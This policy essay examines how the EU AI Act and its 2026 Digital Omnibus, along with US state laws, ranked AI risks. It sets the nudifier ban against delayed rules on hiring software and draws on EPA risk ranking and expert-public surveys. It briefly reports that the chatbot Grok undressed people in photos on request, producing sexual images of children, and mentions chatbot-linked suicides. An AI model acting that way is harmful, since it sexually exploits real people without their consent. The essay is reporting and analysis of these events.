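In November 2023, with a deal close, France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, objected to binding rules for foundation models. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to a paper seen by Euractiv (2023). ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that developers would publish a model card, a document describing how a model works. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three countries' position to pressure from domestic AI companies and warned that it could jeopardize the entire Act. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were both young companies that built foundation models.

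The Commission proposed a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the rules overall, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model must provide technical documentation and a summary of its training data, with lighter duties for open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk have the extra duties. The three governments failed to keep these duties out of the law, but they got something close to the first year without penalties that they wanted, since the duties began in August 2025 and the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

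Campaigners on present harms were active in the same negotiations. Avaaz's *From Harms to Hope* collected statements from people across Europe in support of Parliament's additions, and stressed that AI's harms were "happening right now". The final Act kept the high-risk tier and added the impact assessment, so attention to frontier models did not push diffuse harms out of the law. The more practical danger was that a dispute over a handful of developers could have defeated the whole bill, including its rules on hiring and benefits.

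### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, before the largest part of the Act had taken effect, the Commission proposed to amend it. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was one of ten packages to simplify EU rules in areas including agriculture, chemicals and cars, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The table shows the main dates, as summarized by the law firm Cooley.

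| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nudifier systems | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on the output of older generative systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

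In late 2025 and early 2026, people using the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that the scandal led to at least 23,000 sexual images of children on X. MEPs responded by adding a ban on nudifier systems to the Omnibus, which the Commission had not planned. They adopted their position in late March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release).

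Parliament then treated the ban as a condition of any deal, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. A session on April 28 collapsed after about twelve hours because negotiators could not agree on how to assess AI built into regulated products, not because of the ban. They reached a deal on May 7. Parliament's two lead committees backed it on June 2 by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The full Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on June 29.

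Support among voting MEPs fell from 89 percent in March to 65 percent in June, mostly because so many abstained. The totals can't show how popular the ban or the delay was on its own, because MEPs cast one vote on the whole text. Anyone who wanted the ban but disliked the delay had to accept both, reject both or abstain.

### Did the vivid harm beat the diffuse one?

In the Omnibus, lawmakers banned nudifier systems from December 2, 2026, and delayed the rules on biased hiring software until December 2, 2027. The Grok scandal made the harm from nudifiers vivid, but it can't have caused the delay, which the Commission proposed before the scandal broke. Without the scandal, the Omnibus would most likely have included the same delay but no ban.

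In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council said that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. The lawmakers argued that without the standards, costs would rise too much to justify the original date. In April, more than forty civil-society groups signed a letter against the Omnibus, arguing that "simplification" hid cuts in the protection of fundamental rights.

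Late standards are an obstacle, since a company can't easily prove that its software is fair enough when nobody has settled how to measure fairness, but they are only part of the explanation. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish MEP who led the work for one of the two committees, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that companies would stay in Europe, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Competitiveness was also the reason for the wider simplification drive, which covered many laws unrelated to AI.

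The pattern of delays fits these causes better than it fits vividness. AI in toys and medical devices also got an extra year, and its rules now start later than those for hiring software. Lawmakers removed most AI in industrial machinery from the Act's direct requirements and left it to machinery law. Yet a child hurt by a toy or a worker crushed by a machine is easy to picture. Developers of both hiring software and medical devices were waiting for technical standards. The duties on general-purpose models, which rely on a code of practice that already existed, stayed on schedule.

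A vivid history did not protect a rule from delay either. The duties that lawmakers put off until December 2027 include the impact assessment that the Dutch scandal helped to bring about. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission proposed the delay, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) was still using the scandal to explain why the Act protects fundamental rights.

### A narrow ban

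The ban was also much easier to pass than a rule on hiring. It covers realistic images, video or audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in a sexual act, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers sexual abuse material involving children. A developer breaks the rule by selling a system meant to produce such material. The developer of a general system breaks the rule only if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce such material. Professional users are liable only if they set out to make such material.

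Companies that already filter requests for sexual deepfakes had little to change, and few people would have publicly defended the companies that don't. By contrast, a duty to look for bias affects employers, banks, insurers and governments, most of which break no law by using the software. American lawmakers also passed narrow rules on sexual deepfakes much more easily than broad rules on discrimination.

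The stories behind the ban were unusual among vivid accounts because most had no named victim. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* quotes Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who led the work for the other committee and says he brought the issue into the Omnibus. He asked people to "imagine a young woman" who finds her photograph turned into an explicit image. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page from the parliamentary group Greens/EFA, lists the possible targets as "Politicians, students, colleagues. Your sister, your daughter." Readers have to imagine the victim themselves, which is easy for nudifiers and harder for a biased ranking of job applications.

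Lawmakers may also have had personal reasons to care about deepfake pornography, whereas few are likely to have lost a job because of screening software. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography, or about one in six of the women. Only eight of the 50, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images, while 22 had pages that placed a nudifier tool beside their portrait or biography. The audit came out after the law passed, so it can't have influenced the vote, but the Austrian Green MEP Lena Schilling had been a target herself.

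The Grok scandal probably caused the ban, since the scandal came first, the ban matches the harm, and lawmakers cited the scandal. As far as the negotiating history shows, it did not take anything away from the people whom the high-risk rules protect.

### What the delay costs

Colorado repealed its duty to look for discrimination, whereas the European duty is still law and has a fixed start date, which MEPs insisted on. Parliament and the Council also rejected a Commission proposal to let developers skip the public register when they judged their own system not to be high-risk. They made it easier to look for bias, too. To compare pass rates, an employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity or health, which European data protection law mostly forbids companies to record. The Omnibus lets more companies process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, although, as Orrick's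 *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes, it doesn't oblige them to.

The sixteen-month delay still has a lasting effect, because the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its developer substantially changes it after the start date. A company that begins selling a hiring program in January 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale under the old date. Under the new one, it may be able to keep selling the program without ever complying, as long as it leaves the design unchanged. Software for public authorities must eventually comply even if it is unchanged, but its developers and users have until August 2030, a deadline already in the 2024 Act. Until then, a benefits office like the one in the Dutch scandal could use an older system without complying.

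### The first days of the ban

Passing a law can also change little in practice. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of December 2. The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. In a test of ten sites using a photorealistic image of a person who doesn't exist, none refused the image because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free. Because the law protects only real people, the test can't prove that the sites break it, but they appeared to rely mostly on asking users to tick a box confirming consent.

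A few days is too short to judge enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule, since the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, should already have made X prevent the Grok images. Shultz and colleagues give a reason to think the new rule was needed, which is that the platform law's strictest duties cover only the largest platforms, while most of these images are on small sites, often outside the EU.

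A week before the ban began, 81 MEPs asked the Commission to enforce it actively instead of waiting for complaints. According to an Austrian Greens press release (Grüne, 2026), three member states still lacked the legal basis to enforce it, and Austria had not named an authority more than a year after the deadline. Lawmakers had treated missing national authorities as a reason to delay the rules on hiring and benefits, but not the ban.

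## Have vivid or diffuse accounts distorted which AI risks come first?

The EU's ban on nudifier systems has taken effect, and its rules on biased hiring software will take effect a year after the ban did. That order is a distortion only if some standard would put hiring software first, and people who complain of distorted priorities often don't state their standard. There are at least three possible standards, and they can rank the risks differently.

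Expected harm is the damage an event would do multiplied by its probability. Expert ranking relies on the judgment of people who study the risks, and can be used where those numbers are unknown. Informed public values give the order that citizens would choose if they knew the facts. Those citizens might reasonably rank a risk higher than expected harm alone would place it because, for example, it falls on people who never agreed to it.

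### The EPA checks its own priorities

The classic test of a regulator's priorities is *Unfinished Business*, a study that the Environmental Protection Agency released in February 1987. A task force of about 75 agency managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems, ranking them separately for cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. The agency's magazine then published the results beside a ranking from national polls, with an article by task force member Frederick Allen (EPA, 1987). The table adds the agency's level of effort, as described in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* by Morgenstern (1987), who directed the agency's policy analysis office.

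| Problem | Staff estimate of risk | Public rank, out of 15 | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | 1 | High |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6 | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10 | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11 | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | 15 | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". Three years later, EPA's Science Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists, returned to the question in *Reducing Risk*, which proposed risk as a common measure for environmental policy. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that the board had found the same pattern in EPA's funding.

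Allen's explanation of the public's ranking resembles the arguments about AI. Chemical waste had a culprit, and people living near a dump had not chosen the risk, whereas indoor air pollution came from familiar, diffuse sources, with nobody to blame. In the poll, 76 percent called chemical waste a most serious problem, but only 16 percent thought any was close enough to threaten their own health. They seem to have been worried about harm to other people, which they had presumably heard about in the news.

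People don't always overrate catastrophes. The public ranked global warming last, although it was potentially the largest danger on the list. Allen thought this was because its effects were too far off to imagine, it had too many causes, and few people had heard of it. Whether a future disaster gets attention therefore depends partly on whether anyone has described it vividly.

The study is weaker evidence that public fear misdirected the agency, because it compared three rankings without tracing how one led to another. Morgenstern attributed much of the agency's agenda to detailed laws from Congress. Congress may have been responding to voters, but voters had also been reading about waste dumps for years because of Superfund. He thought the mismatch was "not necessarily inappropriate". Some risks looked small because EPA was already spending heavily to control them, although this didn't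 explain the low estimates for waste sites.

The staff also had to guess a good deal. They had reasonable data on only about 30 hazardous air pollutants, out of possibly hundreds or thousands. They deliberately left out the cost of reducing each risk and whether people had accepted it voluntarily. Advocates still used the study later as what a note from LSU Law calls a "cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis of all environmental protections. Both people who want better rules and people who want fewer rules can use the claim that priorities are distorted.

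### Should experts correct the public?

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, used the advisory board's findings to argue for giving experts more control. Zubler (1994) summarizes his case in *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, a review with the same title as Breyer's book. In Breyer's account, publicity frightens people, and Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws. Regulators' decisions look arbitrary because the science is uncertain. The public then trusts regulators less and demands still stricter laws. One aviation rule on cabin fires cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a hazardous waste rule cost $4.2 billion per death prevented. Breyer wanted a small corps of career officials, with experience in several agencies and some protection from politics, to move resources toward the larger risks.

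Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate hearings on Breyer's nomination, called this sort of thinking "presumptuous and elitist". He granted that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactors. But he said Americans knew that and feared reactors more anyway, and that political scientists had no right to assume people would change their values after seeing the numbers.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took Breyer's side. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Paul Slovic's collected papers, he argued that people mostly get the facts wrong. They overestimate deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes, partly because of the availability heuristic. If a government acts on those errors, it spends heavily on small problems and little on large ones, and more people die.

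Slovic thought ordinary people's idea of risk is "much richer than that of experts". Experts count deaths, while the public also cares whether a hazard is dreaded, involuntary, unfairly distributed, beyond people's control or likely to harm future generations. Two hazards that kill the same number of people can differ in all these ways, and Slovic thought a democratic government should take the differences into account.

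Sunstein had two objections to Slovic's evidence. First, the researchers supplied the scales, so people didn't bring up these qualities themselves. They may have given bad marks on every scale to any hazard they assumed killed many people. Second, the qualities don't explain some of the rankings. Among 90 hazards, people ranked smoking ninth and marijuana 85th, although smoking is no less voluntary. The simplest explanation is that they thought smoking killed far more people.

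Sunstein conceded that some deaths are worse than others and that regulation fails without public trust. He concluded that government should respond "to people's values, not to their errors". This is a good rule, but it's hard to apply when a single fear contains both. It also assumes that the experts have the facts right. A reviewer of his later book *Risk and Reason* objected that he had to show that the experts were right as well as that the public was wrong.

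Slovic later joined Kahan and others in a reply to Sunstein, *Fear of Democracy* (2006), which argued that disputes over risk are partly disputes about which way of life the law should endorse. They allowed that expert cost-benefit analysis might keep such divisive questions out of the law, and called this perhaps the best defense of Sunstein's program. The word "discrimination" caused that kind of dispute in Colorado, where legislators eventually removed it. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, a Brookings Institution paper, argues that most reform proposals face a more practical difficulty because they conflict with democratic responsiveness, which matters most to the politicians who would have to adopt them. Its one plausible remedy is to give agencies more resources so that they have more control over the public agenda.

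People usually invoke Slovic's argument to defend public fear of dramatic hazards such as reactors, and it could also defend fear of a machine takeover. But the risk from biased hiring software is also involuntary, and its harm is by definition unfairly distributed. Lawmakers who took every factor Slovic lists seriously would have reason to give algorithmic discrimination higher priority, even though few people dread it.

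### How experts and the public rank AI risks

Two surveys allow a comparison for AI like the one EPA made. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters about 18 scenarios, including discrimination, job losses, terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilization. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was about twice as wide for damage. Voters were especially worried about deliberate misuse, such as terrorism.

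The two groups agreed much more on how to rank the risks. Both thought existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. Distortion concerns the ranking, so general alarm among voters isn't evidence of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend balancing effort across all the classes of risk, which they think would largely defuse the argument between advocates of near-term and long-term priorities. That goes further than their data, because people can agree on how likely and how damaging each risk is and still disagree about how to divide a budget between them.

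The later German comparison found a sharper difference on particular harms. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) gave 119 academic AI experts the same 71 statements that their sample of 1,100 Germans had rated (*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). The table again uses a scale from −100 to +100.

| Development within ten years | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Overall value: experts | Overall value: public |
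|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | −80.8 | −43.4 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24.2 | 18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| AI leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | 25.9 | −47.9 | −43.5 |
| AI divides society | 43.8 | 42.4 | −78.1 | −40.1 |

The public expected extinction, loss of control and loneliness more than the experts did. The experts thought it substantially more likely that AI would favor certain groups of people. This resembles EPA's result, because the experts worried more about a diffuse harm and less about a dramatic one.

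Sunstein distinguishes between values and errors. The experts rated extinction as the worse outcome, by 37 points, and disagreed with the public mainly about whether it would happen. That is a disagreement about facts, so in principle one side is closer to the truth. Slovic could have defended the difference as a matter of values if the public had simply dreaded extinction more than the experts did.

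Nobody knows which side is right, and there are reasons not to defer to these experts. Each expert rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each statement. A gap of 10 or 15 points could easily be chance, though the 56-point gap on extinction could not. Most of the experts were German, recruited through the researchers' own networks and published addresses, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. Brauner and colleagues also cite research in which experts forecast only slightly better than laypeople. The American experts had published at leading machine learning conferences, but only 120 of the 8,000 invited took part. Knowing how to train a model also does little to help someone estimate how often welfare offices wrongly stop people's benefits.

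Who the experts are may also affect their ranking. Slovic found that white men in the United States rated nearly every hazard as less risky than women and nonwhite men did, mainly because about 30 percent of the white men rated almost everything as very safe. Female toxicologists in Britain also saw more risk than their male colleagues. The experts in both AI surveys were mostly men. Their judgment may still be sound, but people can easily overlook harms they seldom suffer.

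Even so, the two groups in the German study largely agreed. Across all 71 statements, their average ratings correlated at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value. A government that followed the public on AI would therefore depart from these experts on some dramatic scenarios, but it would not reverse the experts' overall ranking.

### A ranking that depends on one probability

Expected harm seems to avoid these disputes, because it replaces opinions with arithmetic. An invented example shows how far the arithmetic goes.

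Suppose that automated systems wrongly refuse a job, a loan or a benefit to 1 million people a year. Each person loses 0.01 healthy life-years, or about three and a half days, through stress and poverty, for a total of 10,000 healthy life-years a year. Now suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill 10 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 400 million life-years. The expected annual losses are equal if the catastrophe's chance of happening each year is 10,000 in 400 million, or 1 in 40,000.

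If the real chance is 0.0005 percent, the catastrophe causes an average loss of 2,000 life-years a year, and the wrong decisions do five times as much harm. If it is 0.05 percent, the average loss is 200,000, and the catastrophe does twenty times as much harm as the wrong decisions. Ten years without a disaster would be almost certain in either case, so it wouldn't show which figure is closer. The 0.01 is also a guess, but researchers could improve it by tracking people's health after a refusal and comparing it with that of similar people who were accepted, while no comparable study exists for a catastrophe that has never happened.

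A legislature choosing between laws also has to consider how much of each risk a law would remove. Morgenstern made this point about EPA's study, which had estimated the size of each risk but not how much of it the agency could remove. In the example, suppose the annual chance of the catastrophe is 0.01 percent, so that its expected loss is 40,000 life-years a year, four times that of the wrong decisions. A law that reduced the chance by a tenth would save 4,000 life-years a year, while a law that prevented half of the wrong decisions would save 5,000. If the two laws cost about the same, the law against wrong decisions should come first, even though it addresses the smaller risk.

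### How low should the bar be?

Price thinks people shouldn't ignore a possible catastrophe just because its probability hasn't been measured. In reply to *Nature*'s editorial, he proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar", meaning that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency rooms treat many patients for heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one is much worse. On the same principle, anyone who dismisses warnings of human extinction has to meet a much higher standard of proof than the people giving them.

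Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the chance at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk of a disaster that threatens the species.

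The invented example gives a similar answer. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, and each lost 40 years of life, the total loss would be 320 billion life-years. At an annual chance of about 1 in 32 million, its expected harm would equal that of the wrong decisions. The similarity is loose because one figure is a chance per flight and the other a chance per year, but both thresholds are far below the estimates that AI researchers give.

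Price answers two objections. The first is that probabilities for AI lack objective evidence. Price replies that the shuttle engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decisions about risk usually depend on rough expert estimates. The second is that a low bar would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price grants the general point but says it doesn't apply to AI, where the estimates are "very far from tiny".

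The argument works against people who want to dismiss the risk altogether, but it's less useful for deciding what comes first, because taking a danger seriously could mean paying for research, requiring safety reports or halting development. Price wants the same community of experts to work on both short-term and long-term risks, and thinks we would handicap ourselves by choosing only one.

Ordinary people think extinction would have to be much more likely than Price's argument might suggest before preventing it became society's highest priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how high the chance of extinction this century would have to be. The median answer was 30 percent among 185 Americans and 40 percent among 143 Chinese participants, while their median estimates of the actual chance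 were 5 and 15 percent, respectively. The researchers asked about extinction from any cause, not AI alone, in 2022 and early 2023, before most of the public warnings about AI.

A 5 percent chance in a century is roughly 0.05 percent a year, twenty times the probability at which the smaller catastrophe in the invented example matches the wrong decisions in expected harm. These Americans' own estimates would therefore put extinction well ahead by expected harm, but most of them didn't rank it first. In a later survey, 251 Americans placed it sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The wording of the question matters here too, because 63 percent of the first American group agreed that it should be "the very highest priority" when the question mentioned no other issue.

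Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences, and told them to use the method in their answers. The training had no effect on how high a priority people gave to extinction, but it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood from 12 percent to 5 percent. In another experiment, people first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. As a result, the probability of extinction they required to make it the top priority fell from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but they still ranked it no higher against other issues.

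This is some of the best evidence available on informed public values, although participants had only a short online lesson. It suggests that people who understand expected harm may still reject it as a guide to priorities. They might care more about people who are suffering now, or doubt that governments can do much about extinction. The results don't show whether participants had such reasons or had already made up their minds.

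### The laws beside the harms

Knowing how often each harm happens would help in judging the actual laws. But the figures for the harms described so far come from lawsuits, scandals and single investigations, so they can't be added up or compared directly.

| Harm | Best figure | What the figure leaves out | Main laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide or psychiatric crisis after talking to a chatbot | At least seven families suing OpenAI by early 2026 | Families who don't sue, and whether the chatbot was the cause | 14 state laws in the first half of 2026 |
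| Sexual deepfakes | At least 23,000 sexual images of children on X in one scandal | Other sites, and images that nobody reports | Federal 48-hour removal rule; EU ban |
| Wrong automated decisions | Tens of thousands of Dutch parents wrongly accused of fraud | The algorithm's share of the accusations; all hiring decisions | EU duties from December 2027; Colorado's duty of care, now gone |
| AI catastrophe | None so far | How likely the first one is | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois; EU duties since August 2025 |

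Databases of AI incidents don't solve the problem. The best-known ones, such as the AI Incident Database, rely largely on news reports, so they mostly record harms that journalists found newsworthy. A teenager's death that leads to a lawsuit will probably appear in one. If 10,000 people from the disadvantaged group applied through the biased screening program described earlier, 300 of them would lose an interview, but the databases would most likely have no entry for it. A legislator who ranked risks by counting entries would reproduce any bias the press has toward vivid accounts.

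Severity matters as well as frequency. A 16-year-old who dies may lose 60 healthy years, the same loss as from 6,000 wrong decisions in the invented example. The million wrong decisions would then do as much harm as about 167 such deaths a year. Nobody knows whether chatbots contribute to more or fewer deaths than that, so it would be rash to say that the chatbot laws put a small harm ahead of a large one, even if biased decisions affect many more people.

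Distortion is easier to look for when the harms being compared are of the same kind. California's chatbot laws, for example, protect children more than adults. This looks like a distortion if risks are ranked by expected harm, because the death of a 23-year-old counts nearly as much as the death of a 16-year-old. It may not be one if risks are ranked by informed public values, since people may want adults to make their own choices.

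It is harder to say whether Colorado's retreat was a distortion. The experts in the German survey expected bias more than the public did, and Slovic's list of qualities also gives reason to regulate it. Neither shows how large the harm is, and the 2024 act might have cost more than it was worth. But the legislature also removed the yearly check for discrimination, which would have produced some of the missing figures. Morgenstern suspected that the first steps on a neglected risk, such as research, are usually the most worthwhile. Unless someone compares pass rates, Colorado will find it hard to learn whether it ranked the risk correctly.

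### Did frontier bills push others aside?

Warnings of catastrophe could also distort priorities by taking up legislators' time, even if voters' concerns stayed the same. This is unlikely as a general explanation because few AI bills are about safety. MultiState counted 1,102 AI bills in 2025, including a dozen on AI safety. If each of the dozen had taken ten times as many hours as an ordinary AI bill, together they would have used about 10 percent of the time spent on AI bills.

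California is a good place to look for displacement because the same Assembly committee analyzed SB 1047, SB 53 and Adam's Law. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the same month he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, and in 2025 he signed SB 53 and the first chatbot law two weeks apart. New York's Senate passed its broad bill on algorithmic discrimination after the state finished its frontier law. Colorado gave up its duty of care, but it has no frontier law that could have displaced that duty. In Europe, the rules on hiring and benefits became law despite the dispute over foundation models.

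Connecticut comes closest to an example of displacement, because it enacted rules on frontier developers and chatbots after its broad bill failed. But the governor threatened to veto the broad bill in 2024, when no state had a frontier law, so the newer subjects probably filled a gap left by that bill rather than displacing it. The Illinois case is less clear, because nothing in the record connects the passage of its frontier law to the failure of its bills on chatbots and on disclosing AI to customers. A busy legislature could still have chosen to finish only one AI bill.

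Counts of bills and signing dates can't show what committees would have done with the time. A better test would compare the hours of hearings and staff work each legislature spent on automated decisions before and after it took up a frontier bill, with similar states that never took one up as controls.
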